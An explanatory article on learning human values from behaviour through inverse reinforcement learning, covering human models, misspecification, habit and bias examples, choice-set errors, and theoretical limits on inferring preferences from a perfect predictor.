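# Learning human values from behaviour without a perfect model of humans: the objection and the replies

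## How a machine infers what people want from what they do

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that use people's behaviour to estimate what they want. The behaviour may be actions, choices between options, or judgements about somebody else's work. The learner produces a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much a person wants it. A machine can then plan to collect as much reward as possible. The usual alternative is for an engineer to write the reward function by hand, which is easy to get wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, retell a textbook case in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

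Learning the reward avoids that trap, but nobody can observe wants directly, so inferring them from behaviour requires assumptions about how people turn wants into actions. Researchers disagree about how much it matters that these assumptions are partly wrong. The disagreement rests on a small amount of mathematics, which can be introduced with the example of a drive to work.

### A drive to work

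Suppose a commuter drives to the same office every morning. Her *state* at each moment is her position on the road network, the time and the traffic around her. Her *actions* are the turns she can take. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes with certainty and sometimes only with some probability, as when the bridge jams one day in five. The reward function gives each step of the journey a number, which might be lower for a steep hill and a little higher for the road along the river. A *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Researchers call this combination of states, actions, transitions, rewards and discounting a Markov decision process. The commuter's *policy* describes how she actually drives, by giving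 the probability that she takes each action in each state.

Planning starts with rewards and produces a policy. It does this by computing Q(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and driving as well as possible from then on. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a driver reaches a fork. The motorway gives an immediate reward of −1 and leads to a stretch worth −2, so its Q is −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8. The lane through the village gives an immediate reward of −2 and also leads to a stretch worth −2, so its Q is −3.8. Given the rewards, a planner calculates Q for each action at every junction and chooses the action with the highest value.

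Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs this calculation backwards. The learner has the road network and a record of the commuter's turns, and looks for the rewards that would explain those turns.

A machine that only copies the commuter's turns will reproduce her habits, including the jam she joins every Friday. It will also be useless when the bridge closes, if she has never driven with the bridge closed. A machine that has her reward function can plan a new route, including on roads she has never tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the subject across economics and computer science, describes an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, an ant that had learned by imitation failed completely, while one that worked from an inferred reward developed a crawl. In the largest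 published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers at Google inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

A reward function is useful because it lets a machine act in situations where the person never acted, but this also makes errors in it more serious. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred reward and the true one.

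### Three models of the driver

To infer what a person wants from a record of their behaviour, the learner needs a *human model*, a function that maps a reward function to a policy. The learner works backwards from the behaviour, searching for the reward function that the model would turn into it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three common human models.

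The oldest assumption is optimality, which means the driver always takes an action with the highest Q. This leaves no room for mistakes, so if she absent-mindedly turns into the village lane even once, the learner has to find a reward function under which the lane was at least as good as the motorway.

Boltzmann rationality allows for slips. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but any action can happen:

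P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The number β sets how reliably the driver picks the better option. At the fork, where the two values differ by 1.0, β = 0 makes her toss a coin, β = 1 sends her down the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings, and β = 5 on more than 99 per cent. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is much of the model's appeal.

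The third model, maximum causal entropy, has the driver maximise reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. She chooses the policy with the highest expected total of

γ^t × (reward at step t + αH),

summed over the journey. H is the entropy of her policy in the state she is in, a measure that is zero when she is certain to take one action and greatest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets the size of the bonus. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in the place of β. What changes is the values inside it. A Boltzmann driver rates each turn as if every later turn would be perfect, and then slips. Under maximum causal entropy the later randomness enters the values themselves: planning replaces the value of the best option with a "soft" maximum, α log Σ exp(Q/α). If the fork is the last choice on the route and α = 1, arriving there is worth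 about −2.49 instead of −2.8.

Commuters presumably do not enjoy being unpredictable, so the bonus needs another interpretation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that the model rules out no demonstration. Economists derive the same formula differently. In their version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the driver makes no mistakes but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as an empty fuel tank. Under one convenient assumption about how these hidden factors vary, her choices fit the exponential rule exactly. The same equation can therefore describe either mistakes or good reasons that the observer cannot see.

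### From choices to numbers

Now take the fork alone. On 100 mornings the commuter can pick option A, the motorway, or option B, the lane, and she picks A 73 times. With two options the Boltzmann formula shrinks to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(A) − Q(B)))).

If β = 1 and A is worth 1.0 more to her than B, she chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. From choices at that rate, the learner can infer the gap of 1.0 but not how much either option is worth, because adding ten to both values would leave her choices unchanged.

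The inferred gap in value between the two roads depends on the assumed model of the driver as well as on the driver's recorded choices. With β = 2, the same record implies a gap of 0.5. If we assume the driver always chooses optimally, it implies no gap, because such a driver would use both roads only if they were equally valuable to him or her.

This step uses a general method called *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the reward function that gives the observed behaviour the highest probability. The probability of 100 mornings is a product of 100 factors, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a gap of 0 gives a total of −69.3, a gap of 2 gives −66.7, and a gap of 1 gives −58.3, which is almost the highest possible.

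Longer tasks work the same way. When the policy depends only on the current state, the probability of a whole journey is the product of the probabilities of its turns, leaving aside chance events on the road. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) sets this out for a Boltzmann demonstrator. The learner therefore adds up the log-probability of every recorded action and adjusts the reward until the sum stops rising. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this objective to model fraudsters' behaviour.

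The adjustment is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes, hills and river views. The learner guesses the weights, uses the maximum causal entropy model to compute the resulting policy, and adds up the features that policy would collect. It then compares these totals with the commuter's. If the simulated driver climbs more hills than she does, the learner lowers the weight on hills, and it repeats the cycle until the totals match. Gleave and Toyer prove that, for such rewards, matching the totals is the same procedure as maximum likelihood. A Bayesian learner would instead preserve its uncertainty by keeping a probability for every candidate reward function, but Gleave and Toyer report that this approach had worked only in small, simple environments.

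Maximum likelihood can also be put in terms of *KL divergence*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. For a true distribution p and a prediction q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

and it equals zero when the two match. A learner that predicts a coin toss for a driver who splits 73 to 27 has a divergence of 0.11. That is also the shortfall per morning between a score of −69.3 and one of −58.3, and the agreement is no coincidence: raising the likelihood and lowering the KL divergence from observed to predicted behaviour are one operation. The order of the two distributions matters. The average runs over what the person really does, so a model that gives zero probability to something people sometimes do has an infinite divergence, and the optimality model meets that fate at the first slip. Hong and colleagues use KL divergence between the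 real human policy and the assumed one as their measure of how wrong a human model is.

The two-option formula is also at work in the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers output A is

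1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

with r standing for the reward of each output. This is the commuter's formula with β = 1. If 73 per cent of comparisons favour A, then A scores 1.0 higher than B, and once more the data fix only the difference, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes. The fitting is the same too. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that minimising the usual training loss for these comparisons minimises the KL divergence between people's choices and the predicted ones.

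### From economics to value alignment

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an idea they call revealed preference, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the RLHF formula as a binary logit, a standard model in their field. Daniel McFadden gave the logit model of choice its modern form in 1973, and John Rust, who wrote the survey with Rawat, extended it in 1987 to sequences of choices with future consequences. The aim was to predict behaviour under conditions nobody had yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data cannot show what a lower tax would do. Economists who had estimated what Danish car owners want could simulate its effects.

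Computer scientists came to the problem separately, more than a decade after economists began studying sequences of choices. The early papers are Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The second defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, which could be used to teach a machine a skill or to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. It also reported that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, which remains a difficulty.

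That difficulty turned out to be tolerable for the first purpose. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave an algorithm whose policy does nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. They used driving as their motivating example because it is hard to write down how a driver should trade one consideration against another. Later work replaced the assumption of a flawless expert with the exponential models. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied theirs to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had held back for testing.

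The second purpose became the more ambitious one when Stuart Russell proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values, so that a system far more capable than its makers would still pursue what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Russell co-wrote, distinguishes learning what a person wants from coming to want the same things. A robot that watches someone go to the kettle each morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself. Its fixed aim is to maximise the person's reward, and it learns what that reward depends on.

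Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is little help here because it covers only how well a machine does the expert's task, which is about as well as the expert. To serve people's values in situations no demonstrator has faced, a machine needs a reward function that is at least nearly right, and so it needs a human model accurate enough to infer one.

### When the model of the person is wrong

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed human model and the way people really behave. Skalse and Abate define it using two functions from rewards to behaviour, the true function g and the function f that the learner assumes. A person with reward R produces the behaviour g(R). The learner observes this behaviour and infers a reward R′ that would produce it under the assumed model, so that f(R′) = g(R). The model is misspecified if f differs from g, in which case R′ may or may not be close to R.

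The definition supposes unlimited data, and this is what separates misspecification from scarcity. Someone who watches the commuter for only ten mornings might see her take the motorway seven times and infer a gap of 0.85, or eight times and infer 1.39. That error shrinks with watching. After ten thousand mornings the estimate will sit within a few hundredths of 1.0. But if her real β is 2, her real gap is 0.5, and the extra mornings have only made the learner more precise about the wrong number. (This particular error is mild, since doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. Others are not so kind.)

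The Boltzmann model already allows for random mistakes, so a driver who makes them in the way its formula describes is no problem, however often she does so. Systematic mistakes can mislead the learner. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the pitfalls of IRL, give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the traveller knew the opening hours will conclude that the trip had some other purpose, such as a walk. In fact, the traveller wanted a drink and acted sensibly on a false belief. The mistake is systematic because anyone with the same belief would make the same trip.

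Their second example shows that adding noise to the model does not fix this. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about it but puts it off until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans first used a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from an unknown amount of random error. After six days of waiting, this learner was very confident that the task mattered less to her than the bother of doing it. When she finally did the work, its estimate of her reward returned to roughly where it had been before the first day, because it could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the immediate future, never became confident that she did not care. Alice is invented and the problem is very small, but the comparison is clean because each learner was given the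 same nine days of behaviour.

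## The objection, premise by premise

Alice's nine days are a small instance of a general argument against using reward learning to give machines human values. The argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour reveals what people value only through a human model.
2. No human model will ever be perfect.
3. Small errors in the human model can cause large errors in the inferred reward.
4. A capable machine that pursues a wrong reward can do great harm.

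Critics conclude that reward learning is ill-founded. Hong and colleagues, who go on to argue against this view, give one of the plainest statements of the case for it: if small modelling errors can ruin the inference, then "the entire framework of reward learning seems ill-fated". The critics reason that perfect models of people will never exist, so there will never be a guarantee that the machine avoids something catastrophic by the standards of what people actually value.

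### What follows from the premises

That passage contains two conclusions. The strong one is that the framework is ill-fated and researchers who want machines to serve human values should look elsewhere. The weak one is that even a very accurate human model does not guarantee that the reward inferred with it will be close to the true one.

The weak conclusion follows from the premises. The strong one needs more, because premises 3 and 4 only describe what can happen. If a drug can cause liver failure, its maker cannot promise that it is safe, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it will also ask how often this happens, to which patients, and whether a blood test would catch it early. Similarly, to reach the strong conclusion, critics have to show that people's real departures from the usual models are of the damaging kind, and that nobody would notice the damage in time.

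Even so, the lack of a guarantee matters more here than it would for a route planner, because Steinhardt and Evans have in mind machines that are much more powerful than any living human and act with much broader scope. A commuter can ignore a navigation app that misjudges which roads she likes, but if a machine rebuilt the road network on the same misjudgement, she would have to live with the result.

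Researchers who reply to the argument dispute different premises. Almost everyone accepts premise 1, but some would change the evidence by asking people to judge outcomes instead of observing their behaviour. The learner then needs a model of how people judge, which may or may not be easier to get right. Researchers who build better human models usually accept premise 2 as well, and expect the models' errors to keep shrinking. That helps only if smaller modelling errors lead to smaller errors in the learned reward, so their reply depends on the dispute over premise 3.

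Hong and colleagues dispute premise 3. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the modelling error, although they also construct tiny biases that produce enormous reward errors. By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The last group of replies, to premise 4, is that a machine might do little harm even when its inferred reward is wrong, if it treats that reward as uncertain and lets people correct it.

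### Where the assumptions come in

The reason for premise 1 is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that different combinations of reward function and planning method can produce the same actions. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may care little about safety, or may have looked only two steps ahead.

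Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots in a cockpit. Someone attacks one of them, and he hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence about his values depends on what went on in his mind before he struck, which the video does not show. An engineer who runs standard action-recognition software on the footage assumes an answer to this question without noticing.

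Rawat and Rust reach the same view from economics. They write that researchers can recover preferences only by imposing strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about rewards and beliefs in advance. In their example, a self-driving car trained on urban driving may do well in the city but fail in the countryside if the learner doesn't separate what drivers want from how city traffic moves. They also report successes, including economic models that were fitted to the control group in a field experiment and correctly predicted how the treated group would behave. Approximately correct assumptions were good enough there, although the experiment tested predictions of behaviour, not values.

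### How people differ from the models

Psychologists and economists have documented systematic biases for decades, and their findings are the main evidence for premise 2. Hong and colleagues list giving too much weight to the immediate future, unwarranted optimism, and the distortions described by prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between risky options.

Choices between money now and money later are among the best-documented cases. Many people would take $500 today over $550 in a year, but would wait a year for $5,500 instead of taking $5,000 today. The later sum is 10 per cent larger in both cases. If the value of money is proportional to its amount, a planner with a single discount factor must make the same choice both times. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) tested five such anomalies on 13,629 people in 61 countries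 and found them at consistent rates across the sample. One of the five was the bias towards the present that would explain Alice's delay. The usual human models have one fixed discount factor and leave these anomalies out.

The list of known human biases is unsettled, so a modeller who tried to add them all could include some that people don't have. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated well-known experiments on how people think about money. As in the original experiment, people who had lost $10 in cash were more willing to buy a theatre ticket (90 per cent) than people who had lost the ticket itself (77 per cent). But the replication found no reliable evidence of another textbook bias, a greater willingness to spend 20 minutes saving $5 on a $15 purchase than on a $125 one.

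The available theories are also narrow. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* points out that prospect theory doesn't explain how people learn, plan or explore. Most models of the mind likewise cover only one kind of problem. People also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even the earlier work that allowed for human error assumed a person's policy is fixed, whereas a commuter new to town is still learning which roads are fast.

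Checking a human model against the truth is harder still. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, note that real people show a mixture of irrationalities, some still undiscovered, and that experimenters have no independent access to anyone's reward function. Asking people to report their rewards would require a theory of how they report them, and a mistake in that theory could go unnoticed. Chan and colleagues therefore tested reward inference on simulated people with known rewards.

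Kim and colleagues recently measured how far a standard model departs from real behaviour. They had 52 people steer a figure across a busy simulated road, choosing at each moment between four directions and standing still. A standard method, which assumes that people plan over the whole future, predicted the exact next action 55 per cent of the time in crossings held back for testing. A version that assumes people's foresight is limited and varies with the situation reached 65 per cent, and in a driving game the same change raised accuracy from 63 to 72 per cent. Some of the remaining misses reflect randomness in people's choices, which no model can predict. But the ten-point gain at the crossing must have come from correcting a fault in the standard model.

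The same experiment provides some support for defenders of reward learning. The reward inferred with the improved planning model was consistent with the one inferred with the standard model, so a sizeable modelling error seems to have had little effect on the inferred reward in this case. But nobody knows what the participants truly valued, so both inferred rewards could be wrong in the same way.

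Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues about how much modelling errors matter, but both groups agree that a perfect model is out of reach, except perhaps, according to Skalse and Abate, in narrow domains. Premise 2 is therefore close to common ground. It proves little on its own, because no scientific model of anything complicated is perfect and many are still useful. The argument needs premise 3 to show why imperfection in this case is a reason for alarm.

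### Noise and habit at the fork

In the earlier example of the commuter at a fork, the motorway (A) is worth 1.0 more to her than the village lane (B). A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 recovers that gap if the assumption is correct.

Now suppose she is noisier than the learner assumes, with a real β of 0.5. She takes the motorway on 62 per cent of mornings instead of 73, and the learner infers a gap of 0.5. In general,

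inferred gap = (real β / assumed β) × true gap.

The ratio is always positive, so the learner misjudges the size of her preference but not its direction. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to longer tasks under the maximum causal entropy model. In that model, a person who is more or less random than the learner expects behaves exactly like someone with the expected randomness and a rescaled reward.

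This does no harm when the machine only has to choose her road, but it can go wrong when the machine has to trade one preference against another. Suppose she is half asleep at the fork but alert when she picks a restaurant, where her true gap is 0.8 and her β is 1. The machine infers 0.5 for the road and 0.8 for the restaurant, so if she can have only one of them, it will give up the road, which she cares about more.

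A habit can do worse. Suppose the commuter used the lane for years before the motorway opened, and often still turns into it without thinking. The habit adds 1.5 to the lane's pull on her, although it adds nothing to what the lane is worth to her. The probability that she takes the motorway is now

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.0 − 1.5))) ≈ 0.38.

A learner whose model of humans leaves out habit sees a driver take the motorway on 38 per cent of mornings and the lane on the rest, and infers that the lane is better by 0.5. The model fits her behaviour perfectly, with a KL divergence of zero, so watching her for longer would not correct the mistake. A machine acting on the inferred reward takes the lane every day, which is 1.0 worse for her than the motorway. When she drives herself, she loses only 0.62 on an average morning because she sometimes takes the motorway, so she would be better off without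 the machine's help.

Psychologists use terms of this form. *Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity* describes a model of choice with a "stickiness" bonus for whatever the person chose last, kept separate from the option's value. This bonus follows the latest choice, so it produces runs of repeated choices that a modeller can look for. The commuter's fixed bonus leaves no such pattern. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, also warn that a model which ignores people's tendency to repeat their choices can make them appear to learn differently from good news and bad news when they do not.

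Habits that conflict with intentions seem to be common. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people six times a day for a week to describe what they were doing and why. Habit had triggered 65 per cent of the behaviours, and 76 per cent matched the person's intentions. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46 per cent were both triggered by habit and intended. That leaves about 19 per cent that were triggered by habit but not intended. These are people's own reports, and an unintended action is not always an unwanted one. Such reports may also understate habit. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, found that people overlook it and credit their behaviour to inner states such as mood.

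The habit example shows that the inferred reward can point the wrong way even when the fit is perfect. It does not quite establish premise 3, because a bonus of 1.5 is not a small modelling error. If the learner had her true reward but predicted her behaviour without allowing for habit, the KL divergence from her real behaviour would be 0.27. She splits 73 to 27, and predicting a coin toss would give less than half that divergence. A much smaller error can also reverse a preference if the preference is weak. If the motorway were better by only 0.1, a habit worth 0.2 would be enough, and the divergence would be 0.005. But the mistake would then reduce her reward by only 0.1 a morning. In a single choice between two options, a small modelling error can reverse only a small preference, so it can do great damage only if something amplifies it.

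### False beliefs, deadlines and boring days

Steinhardt and Evans examine mistakes a learner can make about what a person can do, what the person knows, and what the person is planning. A learner that overestimates someone's abilities may conclude that they strongly prefer not to do something they cannot do. The trip to the closed café involves a mistake about knowledge, and many such cases are more ambiguous. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation leads to a different conclusion about his preferences. Forgetting can also mislead a learner, which may infer from someone's repeated password resets that resetting passwords is the aim.

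Alice's procrastination involves planning, and random noise was a poor substitute for its real cause. In the model, a day of work gives her an immediate utility of −1, waiting gives 0, and finishing the task brings a later reward that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational person who thought the task worth doing would do it on the first day. The learner that assumed rationality plus noise therefore treated each day of waiting as evidence that the reward was worth less than the work. It could then explain her finishing on the last day only as noise, and noisy choices carry little information about what she wants.

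The learner that remained uncertain about her values allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value drops steeply at first as delay increases, then more gradually. Suppose a day's delay halves how burdensome the work feels to Alice. Working today feels like a burden of 1 and working tomorrow like 0.5, so she waits. She faces the same comparison each morning and keeps waiting until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would have made the two learners' conclusions differ more.

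Most people would probably agree with the second learner about Alice, and there is some evidence that they reason the same way. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together, and gave the same data to impartial human judges. Both the program and the judges explained varying choices by false beliefs and strong temptations, not by random error. This agreement does not prove that the inferred preferences are correct, but a better check is hard to find when nobody can observe preferences directly.

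Unlike the fork, another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples shows how a small error in a model of a person can lead to a large error about their values. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that correctly represents the goal, and exactly how the work leads to it, will predict all 100. But the second model is complicated to get right, and two wrong predictions would put it behind the first. If the researcher keeps whichever model predicts better, a slight flaw in the second can lead them to choose the first, which is wrong about nearly everything the person cares about. As plans get longer, the two models' predictions differ on a smaller share of the days.

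The data companies collect makes this worse. Online services observe many people briefly and seldom follow one person through a long plan. Even when they do, the record has gaps. It may show a student reading course notes most evenings but omit the exam, the pass and the internship that the reading was for.

One objection is that real life is more varied than a hundred identical days. A student working towards an exam studies differently from one who loves the subject, and a good enough learner could detect the difference. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but are not reassured. In 2017 they pointed to language modelling, where linguists expected models with built-in grammatical structure to predict text best, but simpler models that ignored this structure did better. The comparison is only suggestive, because predicting sentences is a different task from inferring motives.

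The objection does have force against the example of the 99 days, because the mistaken learner makes a prediction that would eventually fail. It expects the person to carry on with the boring task even when a shortcut to the goal appears, so anyone who watched the person take the shortcut would discover the error. The discovery would come too late if a machine had already acted on the wrong reward by arranging for more of the boring task. Still, more varied data could help here, whereas extra mornings of the same kind could not help at the commuter's fork.

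### Options the person never considered

A learner can also go wrong by misjudging which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping. The shopper did not notice that the same shelf held a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

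The mistake is in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over the options a person could have chosen. If the shopper noticed only one packet, the probability of choosing it is 1 whatever the shopper values, so the purchase gives no evidence about those values. If the robot includes the second packet in the sum, it treats the same purchase as evidence of a preference. The shopper's behaviour fits the Boltzmann model exactly, and the robot's only error is in its list of the shopper's options.

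To find out which errors of this kind matter most, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who shows a robot routes across a grid. Reaching the goal earns 2 points, while lava and extra time reduce the score. The person picks the best route from one set of options, but the robot interprets it as a choice from a different set. The researchers sorted these mismatches into five classes, according to whether the person's set included the best route overall and how the two sets overlapped, and generated 24 random cases for each class. They measured regret by comparing the robot with one that knew the person's real options, so regret is negative when the mistaken robot happens to do better.

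| Class | Did the person have the best route? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too few | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Yes | Too many | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | No | Too many | 0.228 | Too low |
| B3 | No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

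The median regret was zero in every class, because a wrong list of options often left the robot's best route unchanged. The average regret was also close to zero when the person had the best route available. Freedman and colleagues prove that the regrets in A1 and A2 cancel out on average if each mismatch is as likely as the same mismatch with the person's and robot's sets swapped, because the swap turns any loss into an equal gain.

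In class B3, by contrast, the average regret is about equal to the value of reaching the goal, and the worst case is 24.7. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of options includes this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route that the person rejected. The person therefore appears to have chosen the worst option, and the robot infers that they want as much lava and as long a journey as possible, when they want the opposite.

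These were toy worlds with randomly drawn options, so the averages are weak evidence of how often real people would cause such errors. Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal because people assume a goal is meant to be reached. In that world, the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person therefore had to demonstrate a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67. The example was hand-made, but it required only one ordinary assumption about which routes the person had considered. Skalse and Abate cite this work as evidence that errors about the options can in some cases be catastrophic.

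The robot can easily catch some of these errors. If the person does something not on the robot's list, the list must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a cautious default. For the rest, Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards listing too many options, which makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the dangerous B3 less so. If the list includes everything the person considered, then the person preferred their choice to at least one other option on the list, so the robot cannot get their preferences entirely backwards. This holds only if the person considered at least two options. The peanut shopper noticed only one, and the robot was wrong about the wrapping, the price and the quantity.

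## Why predicting behaviour perfectly would still not reveal values

Kim and colleagues scored their model of pedestrians by how many next moves it predicted. If such scores kept rising until a model predicted everything a person would ever do, most people would call it a perfect human model. That phrase can mean two things. A *perfect predictor* gives the right probability for every action in every situation. A *correct split* divides the causes of those actions into what the person wants and the ways in which the person fails to get it. Someone could have a perfect predictor without knowing the correct split, and so without knowing what the person wants.

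### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, removes the practical obstacles in his "easy goal inference problem" by giving the learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. For the commuter at the fork, the table would list which road she takes in every kind of traffic, what she would do if paid to use the village lane, and what she would tell a friend who asked which road she liked. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open, even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

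The table is enough for imitation. A perfectly accurate model would only reproduce the commuter's driving, including her bad habits, although machine-learning researchers normally treat a more accurate model as a better one. To serve her better than she serves herself, a machine would have to depart from the table somewhere, and greater accuracy would not show where. That requires a model of her mistakes, which marks some of her behaviour as error to discard and the rest as worth keeping. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

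Christiano is concerned with decisions that machines are supposed to make better than any available human. He expects ordinary progress in AI to let machines match human experts, so the problem would matter little if people wanted only that. He doubts that standard training could produce the error model, because training needs a score, and predictive accuracy measures only the combined effect of what people want and the mistakes they make. Writing the error model by hand seems to him no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Another approach is to ask what the brain evolved to optimise, but the answer is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what people want machines to pursue for them.

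He accepts that in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubts that this holds for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Almost everyone agrees that a driver stuck in a jam would rather be elsewhere, but people disagree about whether a city council makes a mistake when it spends its money on a park instead of a bypass. Random noise around a best option is a poor description of what they disagree about.

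### Five explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the difficulty into a theorem. In their notation, a person's reward function R and *planner* p, their term for the human model, produce the policy π:

p(R) = π.

The learner is assumed to know the policy π and the environment completely, so further observation would add nothing. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if together they produce that policy. The theorem states that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

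The commuter with the habit, who has a single choice to make, illustrates this. If we remove the randomness, she always follows the stronger pull and takes the lane every morning. The table gives the true explanation of her behaviour and four others, three of which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

| Explanation | How she chooses | Value of motorway | Value of lane | What a machine maximising that reward does |
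|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit (true) | Adds 1.5 to the lane, then picks the higher | 1 | 0 | Takes the motorway |
| Indifferent (degenerate) | Takes the lane whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Takes either road |
| Greedy (degenerate) | Picks the higher | 0 | 1 | Takes the lane |
| Anti-greedy (degenerate) | Picks the lower | 0 | −1 | Takes the motorway |
| Habit reversed | Flips both signs, adds 1.5 to the lane, then picks the higher | −1 | 0 | Takes the lane |

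All five explanations predict that she takes the lane every morning, so no record of her driving can favour one over another. Under the indifferent explanation, she acts by reflex and wants nothing. The greedy explanation works for anybody. It assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, then assumes that the person picks the highest immediate reward. Applied to a whole journey, it implies that she wanted every wrong turn. Under the anti-greedy explanation, she dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option. Acting on those supposed preferences would put her on the right road at this fork, but only by luck.

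Economists know of an explanation similar to the greedy one. Rawat and Rust note that the exponential model always fits behaviour perfectly if the reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability. Every situation is then worth exactly zero, so looking ahead changes nothing and the person appears to want each action for its own sake.

The usual remedy for an ambiguous reward is to watch the person in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes that the learner knows how the person plans. When the planner is also unknown, extra environments may not help, because different rewards can still fit the person's behaviour if each is paired with a suitable planner.

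Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much a machine could lose because of this ignorance. If any reward function might be the true one, then whatever the machine does, it would lose at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function. At the fork, with values between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. A machine that always takes the same road could lose all 2, and one that tosses a coin could still lose 1 on average.

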